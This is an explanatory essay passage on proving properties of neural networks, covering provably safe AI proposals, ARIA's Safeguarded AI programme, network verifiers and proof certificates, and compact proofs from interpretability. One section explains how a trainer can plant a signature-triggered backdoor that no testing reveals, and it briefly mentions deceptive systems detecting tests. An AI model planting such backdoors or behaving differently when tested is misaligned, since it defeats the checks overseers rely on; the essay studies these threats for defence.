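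But Rice's theorem is about programs that can take inputs of any length and may run forever. A network with fixed weights and a fixed input size performs a limited number of operations on numbers of limited precision, so in principle one could check a property by trying every input. For a scan with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has about 2.4 million digits. That is far too many to try in practice, but the question still has a computable answer. An AI agent that keeps notes and carries on working is closer to the programs Rice's theorem covers, though a limit on its memory and running time makes it finite again.

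The theorem also rules out only a procedure that works for every program. A certificate needs a proof for only one program, which the producer chooses. If a property is hard to prove for one network, the developer can train a smaller one, restrict its inputs or add a run-time check. Producers of packet filters had similar options in 1996. In practice, the obstacles are that proofs take a lot of work to find and specifications are hard to write.

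### Two arguments for proofs of safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro nevertheless want proofs for the most powerful AI systems of all. Their argument in *Provably safe systems* has roughly five steps:

1. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.
2. People can rely on a proof that they don't understand. They only have to understand the specification and a checker of a few hundred lines, and AI can search for the proof.
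3. If a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is supposed to follow from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms, and from the fact that computers have finitely many states.
4. A powerful AI that is malicious, or that obeys a malicious person, will find the violation and exploit it.
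5. So the only way to be sure of controlling such systems is to run nothing without a proof, on hardware that refuses to run anything else.

The third step works for a program on a finite machine, because a proof can at worst go through every state, although it may be far too long for anyone to find. The step is weaker for claims about the physical world. There, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation, which may never happen in reality. And a proof guarantees nothing if its axioms are false. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

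Tegmark and Omohundro expect the certified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, since the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". They would use networks to discover algorithms, then have AI convert those algorithms into code with proofs. They think little would be lost, because networks are special for how well they learn, and other kinds of program can run just as efficiently once training is over. A hospital would then get a certificate for the replacement program, not the network. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that one version of this conversion, where an AI turns its own knowledge into code, may require human-level AI, by which time it could be too late.

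*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro also co-wrote, makes a more cautious case. It argues that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft and nuclear plants should have to meet similarly strict safety standards. Testing isn't enough, because it is reliable only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Adversaries look for inputs that the testers missed, and a deceptive system might detect that it is being tested. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

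The developer needs to reason from explicit assumptions, which make up the world model. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI can stay a black box as long as the verifier can approve the system or each of its outputs. The proof can bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out, and the acceptable probability should ideally come from public deliberation.

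A calculation in the paper shows how errors in the world model accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. This is one reason to certify a system for a limited time and then verify it again.

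### Can anyone write the world model?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone would still have to show that a world model matches reality, and would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. *Provably safe systems* envisages DNA synthesis machines that don't operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson argues more broadly that proofs are about symbols and that no drone or DNA synthesiser in use today comes with a proof of how it will behave in the world.

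Omohundro answered the DNA example in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, saying that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list of safe ones, which a biosafety board could draw up. That is much easier to specify, but it replaces a claim about a sequence's effects with a claim about strings of letters, and leaves the board to judge which sequences are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a more demanding check, in which an AI uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. Its example of a medical diagnosis agent likewise assumes a model of the human body, and someone would have to build both models.

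Ammann, another co-author of that paper, replies that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 without predicting its exact value, and a proof that covers everything below 50 covers the real value. This is sound, but a cautious model also rules out safe behaviour, as Linux's analyser did when it calculated a worst case of 1,600 for an 800-byte buffer. A power grid may still run well under such a model, but a model of human psychology that allowed for everything a reader might do with a chatbot's reply would probably rule out every reply. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

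*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives two more answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans must have an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. I don't find this convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every possible plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. That seems right, though the assumptions may still be false.

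People disagree partly because they have guarantees of different strengths in mind. Dickson took the proposal to promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, replied that the specification can contain probabilities, so the aim is to bound the risk. This is true of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but *Provably safe systems* describes making sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

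The objection about specifications is harder to answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that most other approaches to safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. That would help people notice conflicts like the one between the two definitions of fairness, but they would still have to resolve them.

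Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large to verify. Omohundro, on the other side of the debate, agrees that methods for bounding a network's outputs are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Omohundro instead proposes a gatekeeper, a simple program that sits between the AI and the world. It lets an action through only if the action comes with a valid proof, so the certificate covers the action instead of the model.

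### What happened to ARIA's programme

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop this approach. David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched it. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

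Much of that plan has changed. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA called off a project to develop specialised AI for the programme. It explained in November 2025 that it now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities (ARIA, 2025). The £18 million went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA later cancelled a second funding round for applications in physical systems, though existing projects could finish. It had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, but decided that events had proved this wrong.

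Ammann now directs the programme. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

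So the premise that AI would get good at finding proofs has held up better than ARIA expected, and the programme has moved to a field where people can write specifications, though it still supports work on the harder parts. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. The plan includes research on how people could audit these and agree on acceptable risks. It also says that whoever receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them, which is the problem Necula and Lee's recomputed formula addresses.

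### Backdoors that no test can find

A proof can rule out some flaws that testing cannot find. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets anyone who knows a secret make a model give the answer they want, usually by changing the input very slightly. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs will not find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one.

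The backdoored model checks the fine detail of each input for a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, which signature schemes are designed to prevent. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from someone who can read all the weights and the training data.

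The hospital could therefore test a sabotaged model on a million ordinary scans and get excellent results. Those results would accurately reflect the model's average performance, since scans with a valid signature practically never occur by chance. But they can't rule out that someone is able to make such a scan on purpose.

A range claim that covers the altered scans is false for the sabotaged model, so a sound checker will reject every certificate for that claim. But the range must include those scans. The X-ray certificate covers only changes in overall brightness, while a signature would consist of small changes to individual pixels, so the developer could supply that certificate and keep its backdoor.

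A missing certificate, however, is not evidence of sabotage, because an honest developer may also fail to find a proof. That failure is expected for the kind of network whose weights can hide a backdoor. If a fast verifier could usually certify clean networks of this kind from their weights alone, it could also distinguish them from sabotaged ones, which the theorem rules out. An honest developer would have to choose a kind of network that is easier to prove things about, or prove how it trained the model. In the construction with readable weights, the saboteur runs the normal training program on the normal data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers, so a training certificate would have to cover where those numbers came from.

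## Proofs that a network behaves correctly on a whole range of inputs

Researchers have come closest to copying proof-carrying code for claims about a whole range of inputs. Network verifiers could already prove some of these claims, but they returned only a verdict, so anyone relying on "no counterexample exists" had to trust the whole verifier. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified the Marabou verifier to also output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

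The method works on networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and passes the sum on; otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, only linear equations remain, and computers have solved those well since the 1940s.

A verifier checks whether any input in a given range leads to a bad output. If it finds one, the hospital can run the network on that scan and see the wrong verdict, so a counterexample needs no further certificate. If it reports that none exists, the hospital can't confirm this by running the network on a single scan, and a bug may have made the verifier miss a counterexample.

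### A certificate for two units

Isac and colleagues illustrate their certificates with a network of two inputs and two units in a row. Here b is the sum that goes into a unit and f is what comes out:

> b1 = x1 − x2, f1 = ReLU(b1)
>
> b2 = −2 × f1, f2 = ReLU(b2)
>
> y = f2

The query is whether any x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1 can give an output y in the bad region, between 0.25 and 0.5. The answer is easy to work out by hand. Since x1 − x2 is at least 1, f1 is at least 1, b2 is at most −2, and the second unit always outputs 0.

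A verifier that doesn't detect this can split the problem into cases. It first assumes that unit 1 is inactive, then that it is active, and splits the second case in the same way on unit 2. This gives a tree with three leaves. Each leaf contains only linear equations and bounds, and the certificate has to show that these cannot all hold at once.

It does so with Farkas' lemma, a theorem from 1902. If a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds, there is always a list of multipliers, one per equation, that combines them into a single equation that the bounds make impossible. When both units are active, the equations and multipliers are:

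| Equation | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | input to unit 1 | −2 |
| −2f1 − b2 = 0 | input to unit 2 | 1 |
| f2 − y = 0 | output | 0 |
| b1 − f1 = 0 | unit 1 is active | −2 |
| b2 − f2 = 0 | unit 2 is active | 0 |

Multiplying and adding gives −2x1 + 2x2 − b2 = 0, or b2 = −2x1 + 2x2. Since x1 is at least 2 and x2 is at most 1, b2 is at most −2. But an active unit has a sum of at least 0, so this case is impossible.

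The other leaves are easier to rule out. If unit 1 is inactive, b1 is at most 0, but the first equation makes it at least 1. If unit 1 is active and unit 2 is inactive, f2 is 0, but y equals f2 and must be at least 0.25.

The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the query, that every split covers both states of a unit, and that the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction. If a dishonest producer leaves out a case it cannot prove, the split is incomplete and the checker rejects the certificate. The producer makes all the hard decisions, such as which unit to split and which multipliers to use.

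Real verifiers avoid many splits by tightening bounds as they go. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Multipliers alone can't justify this step, because it relies on how a ReLU works, not on a linear equation. The certificate therefore records the new bound as a lemma, along with the rule that permits it. The list of permitted rules is part of the trusted base, as the typing axioms of Special J were, and a false rule could likewise lead the checker to accept a false claim.

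### Results on aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Marabou checked four conditions on each network and reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of the 180 queries.

The certificates for those 113 queries had 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. A network with 300 units has 2^300 possible combinations of states, so the verifier had ruled out nearly all of them in bulk. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. A slower general-purpose solver then found a contradiction in each of them in less than 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts had been right, but some of its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

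Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The full overhead is probably higher, because Isac and colleagues switched off most of the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs for their steps. They left on one unsupported part, which simplifies the query before proof production begins. The certificate doesn't cover that simplification, so a hospital that wanted the 1996 guarantee would need a checker that rebuilds the equations from the weights.

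Checking took about a third as long as solving, a much smaller saving than in 1996, when finding a proof took thousands of times longer than checking it. A regulator would still need substantial computation to check these certificates, about a third of the developer's computing time for every claim.

### Some claims have no short proof

Better engineering can shorten many of these proofs, but probably not all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that shows why. Edoardo Manino built each network from a random formula of the kind SAT solvers handle. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and one output reaches 1 exactly when the inputs make the formula true. A second output detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that no allowed input brings the first output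 to 1 is then the same as proving that the formula has no solution.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Verification queries, which ask whether a counterexample exists, are in NP because the counterexample is such a proof. They are also NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can be translated into one. If "no counterexample" always had a short proof, then so would every "no" answer to a problem in NP, such as "this formula has no solution", and NP would equal coNP. Nobody has proved or refuted this, but most complexity theorists expect it to be false.

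The limit applies to every certificate format, including trees and multipliers. Succinct cryptographic proofs avoid it by guaranteeing soundness only against producers with limited computing power, and the producer still has to establish the claim somehow. The limit concerns only the worst case, however. Developers don't have to sell networks built from random formulas, and they can train networks so that claims about them are easier to prove.

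This training lowers accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six such networks to the competition, some of them for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One classifies 85% of the photographs correctly, and for 60% a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classifies 58% correctly, and 35% provably so. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. Even with this training, a leading verifier failed to settle 5% of 60,000 claims within 1,000 seconds each.

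### Removing steps that the proof doesn't need

A verifier records lemmas before it is clear which ones the proof will need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that traces back from the contradiction at each leaf to the lemmas it relies on, then deletes the rest.

The producer then uses slack in the proof to remove lemmas. In the toy network, the combination of equations came to at most −2 when it was supposed to equal 0, but any negative number would have been a contradiction. If a lemma lowers such a total by only 1, the producer can drop it, because a total of at most −1 is still a contradiction.

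This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average across six sets of networks and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It typically increased solving time by 7% to 20%. The table gives the before and after averages for three of the sets. A proof step here is one list of multipliers, for either a leaf or a lemma.

| Networks | ReLUs | Proof steps | Checking (s) | Solving (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 → 8 | 266 → 288 |
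| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | 1,278 → 1,406 |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 15.9 |

Before minimisation, checking a proof about the digit network took longer than finding it. Someone who received the proof could have rerun the verifier in less time, and the only advantage of checking the proof instead was having to trust less code. After minimisation, checking took about a quarter of the solving time for the digit network and about 3% for ACAS Xu.

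The proofs are still large. An ACAS Xu network produces roughly 600 equations, so if each multiplier took eight bytes, an average proof would shrink from about 1.5 gigabytes to 260 megabytes. Actual files could be much smaller, because many multipliers are zero and needn't be stored. The network's weights, however, take only about 50 kilobytes.

Memory was also a problem, as 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries originally used up the 16 gigabytes available. Deleting unused lemmas eliminated these failures, although 29 queries then hit the five-hour time limit. The digit network was the largest in the study. Isac and colleagues say they included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well.

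### Exact arithmetic and rounding

Computers usually store numbers to a fixed precision and round results that don't fit. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. A verifier performs many such operations in sequence, and a rounding error can make it rule out a case that contains a real counterexample.

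The checker that came with Marabou also rounds. Avoiding division helps, but a hostile producer could still look for multipliers whose rounding errors make a positive total come out negative. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) therefore rewrote the checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Their version was about 150 times slower than the original, but it took less than 40 minutes on every ACAS Xu proof they tried. Minimisation would offset part of the slowdown if it saves as much time here as it did with the original checker.

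In the follow-up, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used Imandra to prove that when the checker accepts the multipliers at a leaf, the equations there have no solution. They also proved some of the results needed to show that the splits cover every case and that the lemmas follow from the rules. They had not yet proved the whole checker correct. Even if they did, the trusted base would still include Imandra and the translation of the network into equations.

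Even when a proof is checked exactly, it describes an ideal network with no rounding. The hospital's network rounds at every layer, in a way that depends on the chip and software, so a certificate that is correct for the ideal network can be wrong about the program the hospital runs. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such discrepancies to find images that were misclassified by networks a verifier had certified as robust. One remedy is to prove the claim with a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error, but that requires working out how large the error can be on the hospital's machine.

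### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on is the best guide to progress in verification. Thirteen tools took part, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track. Like the other leading tools, it relies mostly on bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each layer can produce, much as the hand calculation did for the toy network. It splits the problem into cases only when those ranges are too wide to settle the claim.

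| Networks | Weights | Inputs free to vary | Claims | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | 18 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every claim about it. The comparison is a bit unfair because the set of transformer claims excluded those that a simple method could prove. But transformers are also harder to verify because they use exponentials and multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, so knowing which ReLUs are active doesn't reduce the rest of the computation to linear equations. The certificates described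 above would therefore need new rules to cover transformers.

The hospital's claim about brightness may be among the easier ones to prove, since only one number varies for each scan. The results for the image generators, which have only five free inputs, suggest that such a proof could be feasible even for a fairly large network.

The organisers have no independent way to know most of the right answers. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it so the organisers can run the network on that input. The input must lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output breaks the condition only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, they accept the answer but don't penalise the tools that claimed a proof.

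This works well if somebody finds a counterexample, but otherwise a false claim of proof gets full credit. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when a search of sample inputs suggests that the output stays within the limits. Its author calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox got a perfect score on one set of 60 claims. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT may have been right, but only checkable proofs would show whether its answers were correct, since it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere and the claims had been filtered to remove those with counterexamples that a standard search could find.

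To catch errors of this kind, the team behind α,β-CROWN contributed a benchmark in which some claims are false but the counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. NeuralSAT, fourth overall, received eight penalties on its 60 claims, and α,β-CROWN itself received one. (A penalty can mean either a false proof or a supposed counterexample that failed the organisers' test.)

The competition does not require proofs when a tool reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. It may become more pressing as AI writes more of the verifiers. A small team at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 claims without a penalty. A certificate for each answer would let people check its results without auditing the program line by line, which few would want to do.

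### Ranges of text

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, a 2025 Chinese model with downloadable weights, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's larger vision transformer. Marabou can produce certificates only for networks smaller than VGG-16.

Even with a fast enough verifier, it isn't obvious what the range should be. For an image, the range can include every small change to the pixels. Text has no equivalent, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. A developer could list acceptable substitutes for each word, but a 20-word sentence with four alternatives for each word has about 95 trillion versions.

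The competition's safeNLP benchmark, from Marco Casadio and colleagues, contains two small classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions to chatbots. For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, Casadio and colleagues generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. A language model turned each variant into a point described by 30 numbers. Casadio and colleagues then drew the smallest box that contains those points, and the claim is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

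The best tools settled all 1,080 claims, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. In their experiments on proof size, Isac and colleagues obtained certificates for up to 219 claims from this benchmark, so certificates for a range of text exist in a limited sense.

But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and an unexpected phrasing may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the 128-ReLU classifier, not the far larger language model that turns sentences into points. If that model maps a harmless question and a dangerous one to nearly the same point, no proof about the classifier will reveal the problem.

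Chatbots pose a further difficulty because they write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the whole network again for each. A claim about the first token has the usual form, with the prompt as the input and the token as the output, but a claim about a 200-token reply has to cover 200 runs, each depending on the tokens chosen before it. Casadio and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which a verified classifier screens messages before they reach a larger system. The certificate would then cover the classifier but not the chatbot.

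## Short proofs of average performance from knowing how a model works

Network verifiers suit claims about a small range of inputs, and they don't use information about what the network has learned to do. Buyers often want to know a model's accuracy across all inputs, but running every input is feasible only for toy models.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. The algorithm explains why the network gets the right answer, and a proof can use that explanation much as a proof about a program can use a loop invariant.

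Their proofs have two parts. One is a general argument about a program C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that

> for every model M of this type, C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M

The other part is the computation itself, the record of running C on one particular model. If C returns 0.95, that model is right on at least 95% of inputs. The general argument is short compared with the weights and needs checking only once per type of model, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in C. A consumer can run C on the weights instead of trusting the producer's record, which takes roughly that much arithmetic. A program that always returns 0 is a valid C but useless. Running the model on every input is also valid and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes the most computation.

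### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has about 8,000 weights and one attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in the input contributes to the output. The 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run a model on all of them.

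The model learned a simple algorithm. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 12, 40, 41, 7, the 41 gets about 77% of the weight, the 40 gets nearly all the rest, and the model outputs 41. The input 40, 40, 41, 40 is harder because the 41 gets only 53%. A direct path from the last number to the output contributes very little.

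The first shortcut relies mainly on how the model splits into these paths. Because the head takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than copies of the worst one would. To cover 12, 40, 41, 7, C only needs to check inputs made up of the 41, the final 7 and one other number from the list. That leaves about 64^3 combinations, and C can compute each path once and reuse the results. C assumes the least favourable order and counts an input as a failure whenever it can't prove that the model's answer is correct.

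An even shorter proof uses more of the explanation. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so C can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst member of the group. C also computes the most harmful effect of the direct path once, instead of separately for each combination.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
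| Run every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Split the model into paths | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. Only the amount that the proof can establish changes.

### Why the bound loosens

The last two rows differ by one trick, which shows how a proof can lose accuracy. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. A proof that saves time by finding the minimum of each term separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second. It shows only that the sum is at least −10, because it uses y = 0 in one term and y = 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues' trick moves the part of the second term that depends on y into the first term before taking the minimum.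 In this example that gives the exact answer, 0, but the trick works only when someone knows which part to move.

The proof has to assume the most harmful possible combination of whatever the explanation leaves out. In these models, the table of attention scores is the product of several matrices and has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only the main pattern of each matrix and bounding the leftovers would take little computation. Each leftover is small, but when Gross and colleagues assumed they combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof established practically nothing. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, which takes more operations.

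A bigger network makes the problem worse. If a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs that are each off by 0.01 in an unknown direction, the total could be off by 100, though it will typically be off by about 1 if the errors are independent. The error bound for the next layer then starts from 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, understandable to humans, why such errors cancel out. In that case, interpreting the model better would not give a short proof that they do.

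### Clock arithmetic and rearrangements

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed a layer of ReLU neurons, which the first study had avoided. Their one-layer transformers add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The models represent numbers as waves, and the layer's 512 neurons have to double the frequency of each wave. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons do this by numerical integration. Each neuron acts as a thin rectangle under a curve, and the areas add up to approximately the right wave. A checker can bound the error from the widths and positions of the rectangles alone, without running the model on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

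In the main model, the true error of this approximation was 3% to 5%, and the upper bound proved by the quick method was 48% to 70%. A bound below 100% means the explanation has some content, but this one is more than ten times the true error. It also covers only one layer's output, not the model's accuracy.

The results were better for networks that combine rearrangements. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 one-hidden-layer networks to take two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and predict the result of doing one after the other. Their checker receives the weights and an explanation that labels every neuron with its supposed role. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and because that network is symmetric, the checker can check it with a single run. The checker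 then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the ideal ones. On any input where the ideal network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than that bound, the real network must be right too.

This is close to proof-carrying code, because the checker doesn't rely on the explanation being correct. A false label makes the idealised network a poor match, which lowers the bound, but the bound can never exceed the true accuracy. Checking took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and the time saved would grow with the number of rearrangements.

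The method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks it failed on work differently from how the explanation describes. For the 55 that fit the explanation, the average lower bound on accuracy was 91.7%. Proofs based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, which had passed the usual experiments, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge between rival explanations for reasons like this (Jaburi worked on both papers). So far, compact proofs have arguably been more useful for testing explanations than for certifying models.

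### Language models

People had to write all of these proofs by hand for each type of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model with one list of features, ideally ones that people can interpret. The recipe turns any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes, by bounding the error at each layer from the error at the layer before:

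> error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error made in this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. For TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories, the bound for the whole model was vacuous, meaning that it ruled nothing out. For a single layer of neurons, it was not.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gets exact results by making a much narrower claim and changing the model. The task is to choose the right closing quotation mark, single or double. In a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), Somani removed the normalisation layers, replaced the learned attention pattern of the relevant heads with short readable programs, and retrained only those heads' outputs. The resulting circuit, a path of three connections through one layer of neurons and one head, chooses correctly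 on all 1,280 listed prompts. A checker confirmed this in 67 seconds, along with three other properties: irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect the choice, every connection is necessary, and small changes to the final internal state never change the choice. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to confirm that it chooses correctly on them. That would not have confirmed the last property, which covers infinitely many states.

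The certificate applies to the rebuilt circuit. Before the programs were inserted, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 choices right with the two heads that seemed responsible for the task switched off, so it had another way of doing it. For closing brackets, which takes essentially the same algorithm, the only exact circuit Somani found used all 144 heads.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements about individual attention heads without changing the models. One such statement was "this head attends most to the earlier copy of a repeated name". Earlier researchers had attributed exactly this role to two heads in GPT-2 small. Zhang and colleagues let every number in the model's representation of the prompt vary by up to 0.0005. The statement then provably held on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other.

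These changes are far smaller than replacing a word with its nearest neighbour. The proofs are also complete only for the first layer. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. This is sensible engineering, but the resulting certificate is not sound. On GPT-2 medium (355 million weights), they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. A search for violations suggested that the claim might hold in up to 90.9% of cases. Even when a head attends to the right name, the model can still give the wrong answer.

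### What a BlockCert certificate contains

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, takes proof-carrying code as an explicit model and comes closest to its packaging. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to a running internal state. For each block, BlockCert produces a surrogate, a standalone version that a small interpreter can run, and a certificate that lists:

- the model, the block and the prompts used
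- how far the surrogate's output was from the original's on those prompts
- the thresholds for passing, such as an error of at most 0.01 on at least 94% of tokens
- cryptographic hashes of the files, so that nobody can swap them later

The consumer runs a small Python program that checks the hashes and repeats the measurements. Andric tried this on GPT-2 small with as few as two prompts, on all 22 blocks of TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) with up to ten prompts, and on three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B.

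Andric proved a theorem in Lean that extends the analysis from single blocks to the whole model. It multiplies each block's error by the magnification factors of all later blocks and adds up the results, much like the crosscoder recipe. The theorem is correct, but it assumes facts about the blocks that BlockCert mostly doesn't prove.

| Ingredient | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Rule for combining the blocks' errors | proof in Lean |
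| Error of each surrogate block | measurement on the sample prompts |
| Magnification by attention | calculation from the weights |
| Magnification by the layers of neurons | a network verifier, for five TinyLlama blocks and a limited region |
| Quality of the whole model's predictions | measurement on the sample prompts |

The theorem requires an error bound that holds for every input, and testing ten prompts can't establish one. The magnification factors are also a problem, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five TinyLlama blocks. If the other blocks are similar, the theorem allows an error in the first block to grow by a factor with more than 100 digits. The largest deviation Andric measured was 2.13.

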